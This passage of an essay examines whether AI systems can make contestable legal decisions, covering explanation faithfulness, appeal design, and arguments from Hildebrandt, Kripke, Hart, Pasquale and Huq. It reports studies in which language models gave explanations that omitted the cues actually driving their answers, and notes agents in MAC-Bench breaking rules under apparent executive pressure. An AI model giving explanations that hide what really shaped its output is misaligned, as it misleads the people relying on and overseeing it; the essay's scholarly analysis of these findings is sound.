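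One way to test whether an explanation reflects the real basis for an answer is to add something that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning questions with misleading cues, such as a user's guess at the answer. The cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. Of 426 reviewed explanations that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the cue. The others gave plausible reasoning for the wrong conclusion.

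Newer models that reason at length before answering did better, but they still usually failed to mention what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may have changed. But a claimant can't assume that an explanation is complete just because it is long and carefully argued.

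Comparing a model's rationale with an expert's does not show whether the rationale describes the model accurately. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied methods that extract the reasons behind a model's predictions of human rights rulings, and found that legal experts disagreed with the extracted reasons. The methods may have misdescribed the model, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on words no lawyer would consider important. In the second case, the odd explanation would be valuable because it reveals a fault in the model, and a method that produced more lawyerly reasons would hide that fault.

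The reasons people give for their decisions can also differ from their real ones. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy for the defendant, although it seems to have affected their votes. An appeal court can partly work around this by checking whether the stated reasons support the result, regardless of the judge's real reasons. That check is enough when the law settles the answer, but it protects people less when several results would be lawful and the only unlawful thing is the judge's real reason for choosing one.

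Anyone with access to a model can test whether a particular fact affects its decision by changing only that fact and submitting the case again. A judge can't be tested this way, because nobody can make a judge decide the same case again without knowing, for example, that the defendant was likeable. The homeless man's application could be submitted to the model once without an address and once with one. If the result changes, the model's decision depends on the address, regardless of its written explanation. With a language model, whose answers can vary between identical runs, the tester would have to submit each version many times and compare how often each succeeds.

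### Explanations that discourage appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. The results, on scales from 1 to 7, come from a press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*:

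| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy.

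Fewer appeals are a good thing if the people who give up had no case. An explanation that supports contestability should discourage those people and encourage people with a good case. The reported figures don't separate the two groups, so we can't tell from them whether explanations helped anyone to recognise a mistake. The homeless woman would not have learned from a general account of how a program works that the authority had misapplied the statute, but the account might have persuaded her to trust the result. People who have lost their home or their benefits may also behave differently from volunteers imagining a case.

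An organisation could exploit this effect. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns that a decision-maker can shape an explanation to make a challenge less likely. It also questions whether a counterfactual would usually give a person enough information to contest a decision in court. An organisation could therefore meet its duty to explain with a friendly, truthful explanation that reduces complaints but contains nothing a lawyer could use.

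### Designing systems that people can contest

Researchers have proposed building a way to challenge decisions into the system from the start. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal. The homeless man could then re-enter his application with an address and see the refusal change to a grant, without depending on the authority to choose that question. Both proposals limit the number of questions, which an organisation may want in order to protect its model from copying. But ten questions would cover very few of the 1,023 combinations, and many applicants would not know what to try. An advice centre that pooled its clients' questions could search more systematically.

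Argumentation systems take another approach, which *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends for law. The system represents a decision as a set of arguments and records which arguments attack which others. In the standard method, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat everything that does. Here is how a hardship claim might go:

1. The applicant earns more than 1,000, so the authority should refuse.
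2. Refusal would cause undue hardship, so the income limit should not decide the case. This attacks argument 1.
3. The applicant has savings, so there is no undue hardship. This attacks argument 2.
4. A court has frozen the savings, so the applicant can't use them. This attacks argument 3.

The refusal stands if only the first three arguments are considered. Argument 4 defeats argument 3, so argument 2 stands and defeats the refusal. The applicant can see which claim to dispute, and both sides can follow how new evidence changes the result. This is closer to the kind of hearing Waldron describes than a score is.

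The difficulty is getting from real cases to the list. Someone must decide whether frozen savings defeat the argument from savings, and "undue hardship" remains as open-textured as before. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise Algocate, an earlier tool that generates evidence for and against a decision, because it requires a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. If a learned system makes the decision and another program constructs the arguments afterwards, the arguments may also fail to reflect how the system reached its decision.

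Other designs concern the organisation around the model. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2023) brings together features such as explanations, channels for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system. The reviewer matters most, since people who check automated advice often miss its errors. An authority could give the case to someone who did not sign the refusal and have them decide it again from the statute and the evidence before they see the score. It could also give the reviewer enough time, and the power to grant the allowance without a manager's approval.

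Tests of such designs have mostly measured how fair people think they are. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people loan decisions with different safeguards. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A procedure can seem fair and still correct nothing. A better experiment would plant known errors among otherwise correct decisions, give people different ways to challenge them, and measure two rates:

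- the share of wrong decisions that challenges put right
- the share of correct decisions that challenges spoil

A design that raised the first rate without much effect on the second would improve contestability, even if users trusted the system less.

A successful challenge may also reveal an error that affects many other people. If the homeless woman wins, 139 other entitled applicants without an address were also unlawfully refused, and most will never hear of her case. The authority could rerun the model on every past refusal with an address filled in and reopen each case in which the result changes. In the allowance example, this would find all 139 without anyone else having to appeal.

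## Is there anything in law that learning from data cannot capture?

Engineers could fix many of the faults that people object to by training a system on lawful decisions, giving it the current statute and letting applicants test it with their own questions. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that such a system would still lack something that law needs.

Some of these arguments concern capacity, meaning what a system can do, while others concern standing, meaning whether its output has any authority to settle the matter. Opinion polls illustrate the difference. If a poll misses people without telephones, a better poll can include them. But if a country abolished elections and gave office to whoever led the polls, even perfectly accurate polls would not give the winners authority, because that comes from votes rather than a correct forecast of them.

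### Text, data and code

Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor of law and technology in Brussels, has the most developed theory of what automation could take away from law. She distinguishes three forms of law, which Sileno (2021), in *code-driven law?*, also sets out:

| Form | Where the norm is | How it produces a result |
|---|---|---|
| Text-driven | Statutes, judgments and contracts | People interpret the words and argue about them |
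| Data-driven | Patterns fitted to past decisions or legal texts | A system predicts or classifies |
| Code-driven | Conditions that a programmer wrote in advance | A computer executes them |

Systems that learn from data can be combined with systems that apply fixed rules. *Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) gives the example of a car that detects its driver's fatigue and a contract, written as a program, that raises the insurance premium once the measured fatigue passes a fixed threshold.

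Her case for text begins with the printing press. According to COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from a research project built on her work, a legislature that prints a statute loses control over how distant readers will understand it. Its members may be out of office or dead when a dispute arises. Readers therefore have to interpret the words and can disagree about them, so someone has to settle the disagreement. Under the rule of law, an independent court does this, not the government that wrote the text. The study claims only that printing made the rule of law possible, not that it caused it.

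The argument against automation then has three premises:

1. Legal protection depends on people being able to dispute what a norm means before a court that is independent of the norm's author.
2. They can do this because a text leaves its meaning partly open.
3. Code and data fix the meaning beforehand. A programmer has to remove ambiguity before a computer can execute a rule, and nobody can train a system on future data.

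If all three are true, law that took effect directly through code or data would no longer give people the protection it does now. Hildebrandt's *Introductory Address* (2023) calls law "fundamentally incomputable" and rejects the common wish to close the gap between a rule and its execution. She thinks the gap protects people because it lets a court say that the government has misread the law.

The Dutch childcare benefits statute was open in this way, which let the Council of State abandon its all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. A system trained on decisions up to that September would have learned the harsh reading, with little in the data to indicate that it would change. But the statute had been just as open while families were losing their homes. Openness protects people only when someone argues for a better reading and a court adopts it.

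The third premise is the weakest. Dutch judges had no access to future decisions either. They could adopt a new reading because they had the text, which a language model can also have. When He and colleagues gave models twelve different instructions on how to interpret the same rule, the models often reached different verdicts, so their training had not limited them to one meaning. Hildebrandt's claim is right about a function fitted to past outcomes but too strong for a system that reads the statute and both sides' arguments. Such a system may still be less open to new readings than a judge. GPT-4o upheld the war crimes conviction under every judicial philosophy that Posner and Saran told it to adopt, though newer models may not share this limit on capacity.

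This reply does not refute the first premise. Suppose an agency chooses a model, writes its instructions and treats its output as final. Even if the model interprets the statute flexibly, the agency is deciding what the law means in its own disputes. A court with the power to overrule the agency would change that, but a better model would not. Hildebrandt accepts legal technology as a tool for human decision-makers but objects to giving its output the force of law.

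### Rival models

Hildebrandt's remedy for data-driven systems is "agonistic" machine learning, from the Greek word for a contest. Hildebrandt's *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019) argues that because the same person can always be computed in several ways, companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning should have to explore other ways of turning a person or an action into data, and make those alternatives available. An earlier article, *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), proposes requiring developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system's decisions to question its design as opponents question each other in court.

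In the allowance example, an applicants' group might build a rival model trained on what the statute required rather than on what officials did. Another rival model might measure hardship by the money left after rent and medicine. If the authority's model rejected the 140 entitled people without an address and the rival models did not, the authority would have to defend its choice of data.

This would catch a mistake that the test proposed by Freiesleben and colleagues would miss, because their models would all learn from the same refusals. Hildebrandt's rival models can differ in their labels and in how they describe people, which is where the unlawful habit entered. But building rivals takes money and expertise, and a disagreement between models does not show which is right, so a court would still have to decide that by reading the statute.

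### Does a judge need to share our world?

Hildebrandt also argues that learned systems do not share a world with the people they judge. Human judges have to navigate the same physical facts and institutions as everyone else, and they rely on much knowledge that nobody writes down. Hildebrandt's *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (2021), where ALI stands for artificial legal intelligence, describes such systems as parasites on this shared world, working only on the traces that people leave in it.

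In one of her examples, an algorithm that learned from the records of pneumonia patients treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. It was accurate on the data, which showed only the results, but doctors immediately saw that it was wrong. They knew that hospitals routinely admit such patients, and this care may be why the patients did well.

That system lacked a piece of knowledge that someone could supply by recording who was admitted. A language model may have read that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Human judges also have gaps in their knowledge. A judge who has always had a home may understand less about living without an address than a model that has read thousands of first-hand accounts.

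Judges are bound by the law they apply, and learning from more data would not put an AI system in that position. A judge who interprets the tax code strictly also pays tax under it, and one who weakens tenants' rights may have children who rent. The rule of law requires that rules bind officials too, partly because people who must live under a rule have a reason to apply it with care. An AI system has no taxes or rent to pay. The officials who run it do, so the law can bind them even if it cannot bind the system. But few benefits officials expect to claim the benefits they administer, so this safeguard is already weak among human officials.

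### Finite data fit many rules

A more abstract argument is that no set of examples can fix which rule a learner has learned. Take the sequence 2, 4, 6. The obvious rule is to double the position n, but every rule of the following form also fits:

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The last term is zero for the first three positions, whatever the value of c, but the fourth number is 8 if c is 0, 14 if c is 1, and 2 if c is −1. The same approach works for a longer sequence, with a longer formula.

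The same is true of legal tests. GPT-5 chose the correct state's law in all 200 runs of the car accident case. Its answers fit the rules described in the documents, but they also fit the rule "use the law of the place of the accident if the court's state begins with W". The 200 answers alone do not exclude this second rule, although nobody believes that GPT-5 followed it.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the problem famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to add two each time and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke gave a sharper example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If you have never added a number as large as 57, all your past additions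 fit both plus and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that you meant plus, so that 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

Your past answers cannot settle what you ought to answer now. A formula in your head cannot settle it either, because you could interpret its words in more than one way. You may be disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition determines only what you will answer and leaves open whether you ought to. This is Hart's distinction between a regularity and a norm, applied to one person.

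One argument against legal machines applies equally to law students. A critic could argue that law requires officials to follow its rules, not merely to have agreed with them so far, and that training cannot establish that a system does this. The system learns from finitely many examples, which fit many rules, so nothing in its training makes it true that it follows the right one. But law students also learn from a finite number of cases, and Kripke meant his puzzle about rule-following to apply to everyone.

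His answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that we cannot say that a person considered alone is following a rule. We say that a child can add when her answers agree with other people's often enough, and the others correct her when they don't. *Introductory Address* draws on the same idea in describing rule-following as taking part in a practice. Hildebrandt uses this idea to argue against calculation, but the idea does not exclude machines, because people can correct machines too.

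Human learners do have an advantage in practice. Every learner needs some assumptions about how to generalize from its examples. A learner without any "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances", as the computer scientist Tom Mitchell puts it in a passage quoted in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*. People share bodies, upbringings and, if they are lawyers, a professional education, so they tend to generalize in similar ways. A learned system gets its assumptions from its design and earlier training. It could agree with lawyers on every ordinary case and then do something bizarre in an unusual one. Testers can look for such cases, and better systems may produce fewer of them, so the machine's disadvantage is a matter of capacity.

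The community's answer also depends on who does the correcting. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, describes her view that norms are the changing result of interactions within groups, not a fixed truth to build into AI. When a higher court reverses a judge, the judge gets reasons, can criticise them, and may see a later court adopt the rejected reading. Currently, a company's staff and the people it pays to rate answers do much of the correcting of a language model. For the legal community's corrections to matter, the rulings of appeal courts have to reach the system and change what it does. The system would then be in roughly the position of a junior official, who learns from reversals but seldom changes the court's mind.

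### Who has to accept the rules?

Hart's idea of accepting a rule gives a more direct reason to doubt machine judges. If law depends on acceptance and a learned system cannot accept anything, letting such systems make legal decisions might seem to reduce law to mere regularity of behaviour.

However, Hart required acceptance only from officials. In *The Concept of Law*, he set two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey the valid rules, for whatever reason, and officials must accept the rule of recognition, which fixes what counts as valid law, as a common standard. Individual courts may occasionally depart from it, provided that officials generally treat the departures as lapses. Speed cameras do not threaten the existence of traffic law, even though they cannot accept rules, because the officials and judges who use their pictures treat the speed limit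 as a standard.

The number of decisions a machine makes therefore matters less than its place in the hierarchy. Suppose a system replaces every official who decides allowance claims, while human judges still hear appeals. The judges can treat the system's departures from the statute as mistakes and overturn those decisions. If systems then replace the judges too, no human official will be left to treat a departure as a mistake, though citizens still may. Hart's second condition would fail, unless the systems could accept the rules. The highest court is the hardest to replace, because its decisions help determine what counts as valid law and no other court can correct it.

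Present AI agents show little sign of accepting a rule as the standing commitment that Shapiro describes. In the simulated offices of MAC-Bench, they broke far more rules when a request seemed to come from a senior executive. But people also give in to their bosses, and a future system might keep following a rule under such pressure and object when others broke it.

Some philosophers would then say that the system had accepted the rule, because Hart did not think acceptance required moral conviction. Others would say that nothing can be committed to a rule unless something matters to it, and no test of the system's outputs could prove them wrong. Legislators do not have to settle this dispute if people who accept the rules keep the power to review decisions and use it. Staff at the Polish job centres had this power but rarely used it.

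### Are people owed judgment by another person?

Waldron argues that a tribunal respects a person's dignity by listening to them and responding. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that only people can do this for one another. He writes that due process needs reasons that a "responsible person" expresses in language.

Pasquale opposes the idea that a "rule of law, not of men" would be purest if nobody interpreted the law. His example is a fine that a red-light camera imposes without appeal and a computer takes straight from the driver's bank account. No official's bias affects the fine, but he points out that responsibility has only moved to the people who wrote the software. He wants a particular person to be responsible for each automated judgment and to have to explain it.

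When Pasquale wrote, software could not draft convincing reasons, so requiring reasons in language effectively meant requiring a human author. Language models can now draft such reasons, so the requirement no longer ensures that a human wrote them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a system to read the transcript and evidence in an unemployment benefits case and recommend a decision with its own analysis. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the decision, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy.

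Under this plan the claimant would get reasons in plain language, signed by a person. But a referee can hardly read a hearing transcript in five minutes, and disagreeing with the system would cause extra work. The signature would identify somebody to blame without ensuring that anybody had considered the case. Pasquale's requirement protects people only if the person who signs has also formed the judgment, or at least tested it.

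### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is the most thorough sceptic of such a right. He limits his argument to decisions the state makes in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and leaves out most trials. In these cases, he doubts that humans treat people with more respect than machines do. In a crowded court or benefits office, an official may judge someone in minutes, dislike them for bad reasons and expose their failings in front of strangers. An impersonal machine might be less humiliating. Many defendants already find criminal procedure as baffling as any algorithm. Huq suspects that what remains of the demand for a human decision may be little more than "an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share.

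These are good objections to the claim that human judgment always feels more respectful, but weaker objections to the claim that somebody owes the person an answer. A rude official still has a duty to justify the refusal, and the claimant can complain about both the rudeness and the result.

Huq also argues that the American constitutional right to a lawyer mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will represent them, and so does not show that the law values personal participation for its own sake. But the dignity argument is about who has to listen to the defendant's case, which the choice of a lawyer does not settle. T. R. S. Allan holds that law can claim citizens' allegiance only if they take part in its judgments as responsible equals. Huq does not find this view compelling, but admits that he may lack a complete reply to it.

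Huq's treatment of mistakes is stronger. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious official discovered the error. Huq agrees that the case is troubling but warns against inferring a general right to human review from its benefit in one case, because such a right might have worse effects over time. If a system could take in Taylor's correction itself, her case would no longer be a reason to require a human.

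Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reads him as supporting better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, the predicted result occurs for 80% of the applicants it gives a probability of 0.8. By that measure, the model that copied the officials' refusals of homeless applicants was perfectly calibrated. Huq would not accept such a model, because his right also covers due process and discrimination. So somebody has to decide what the law requires before anyone can say whether a machine is well calibrated in his sense.

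### When nobody is sure what the better decision is

Even someone who knows all the facts may be unsure what they ought to do. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls this normative uncertainty and thinks both sides overlook it. Her title refers to Hercules, Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge.

Suppose that an official is 60% confident that savings frozen by a court still count against a hardship claim and 40% confident that they do not. She thinks that wrongly refusing a poor applicant is five times as bad as wrongly paying one, so she gives the two mistakes costs of 10 and 2:

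expected cost of refusing = 0.4 × 10 = 4

expected cost of granting = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

She grants the claim, although she thinks the reading that supports refusal is more likely to be right. If engineers had told a system to apply the more likely reading, it would refuse the claim. Cox objects that fixing one objective in advance ignores these stakes. Fixing one objective can also lead a system to choose an option that is worse than another on some reasonable views and better on none.

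Cox then applies the same point to human judges. The official's letter will probably say that frozen savings do not count, without mentioning that she doubted this but feared the other mistake more. Her explanation would be incomplete, even though her real reasons were respectable. Cox concludes that requiring explanations to match the real basis of a decision does not favour humans, and that the promise of better decisions does not favour machines.

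The example does not settle whether the official may decide this way. A strict believer in Fuller's congruence would tell her to apply the reading she thinks correct. A program could easily do the arithmetic above, but someone would have to choose the 60% and the costs, and an authority that built those numbers into a system would be applying a single contestable judgment to every applicant.

### Justifications that institutions would accept

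Hadfield tries to keep the benefits of automation while ensuring that people get proper reasons. Hadfield's *Explanation and justification* argues that someone refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal can be justified under the rules of their society, not how the model weighed each factor. A lender can justify a refusal by saying that the loan wasn't profitable, but not by saying that the loan officer lost a poker game in which applications served as chips. The legal scholars Gillis and Simons likewise think regulation should start from who is justifying what to whom.

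Hadfield and colleagues have been exploring a licensing procedure under which an organisation could use an automated system only if its human managers could adequately justify the system's decisions. Under this procedure, an allowance authority would not have been allowed to use the model that copied its officials, because no manager could find a ground in the statute for refusing people without an address.

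A manager might still invent an acceptable reason for a decision that the system had made on a forbidden ground, so a licence would also have to require tests that change one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes. Licensing would give the public someone who answers for the system, but that manager could justify 100,000 decisions without having listened to the people affected, so a claimant who wanted to dispute her own case would still need a hearing.

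### What better systems could not fix

Most of the arguments turn out to contain a complaint about capacity, and several also contain one about standing:

| Argument | What a better system could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open text | It repeats old readings | The authority that runs it decides what its own rules mean |
| Shared world | It lacks background knowledge | It does not live under the law it applies |
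| Rule-following | It goes wrong in unusual cases | Nothing, provided that courts can correct it |
| Acceptance | It abandons rules under pressure | A dispute over whether steadiness amounts to commitment |
| Dignity | It cannot take in a person's objections or respond to them | Nobody has answered to that person |

Standing does not matter for every decision. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective learned system for finding defective water pipes, after pressure from residents, and went back to having people choose where to look, who found far fewer. A pipe has no right to a hearing, so accuracy was a very good reason to keep the system. Pasquale is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences, but he notes that even enthusiasts for automation do not want robots to hand down prison sentences.

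A legislature can give legal force to a system's output, as France did for some administrative decisions, and the parties to a contract can agree to an AI arbitrator. This answers the objection that the system has no authority, but it doesn't mean that anyone has listened to the person affected by the decision, and neither does the signature of a judge who hasn't read the draft.

The need for such a person is greatest when the state refuses something or imposes a burden. A woman who receives the allowance she asked for has little reason to demand a hearing. Of its 1,000 applications, an authority could therefore let a system that followed the statute grant the 700 valid claims and have officials decide the other 300 after hearing from the applicants. Auditors could check the grants for overpayments. The officials would have to decide without knowing what the system had recommended. Since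 every file they received would otherwise be a proposed refusal, the authority would need to mix in some claims that the system would have granted.
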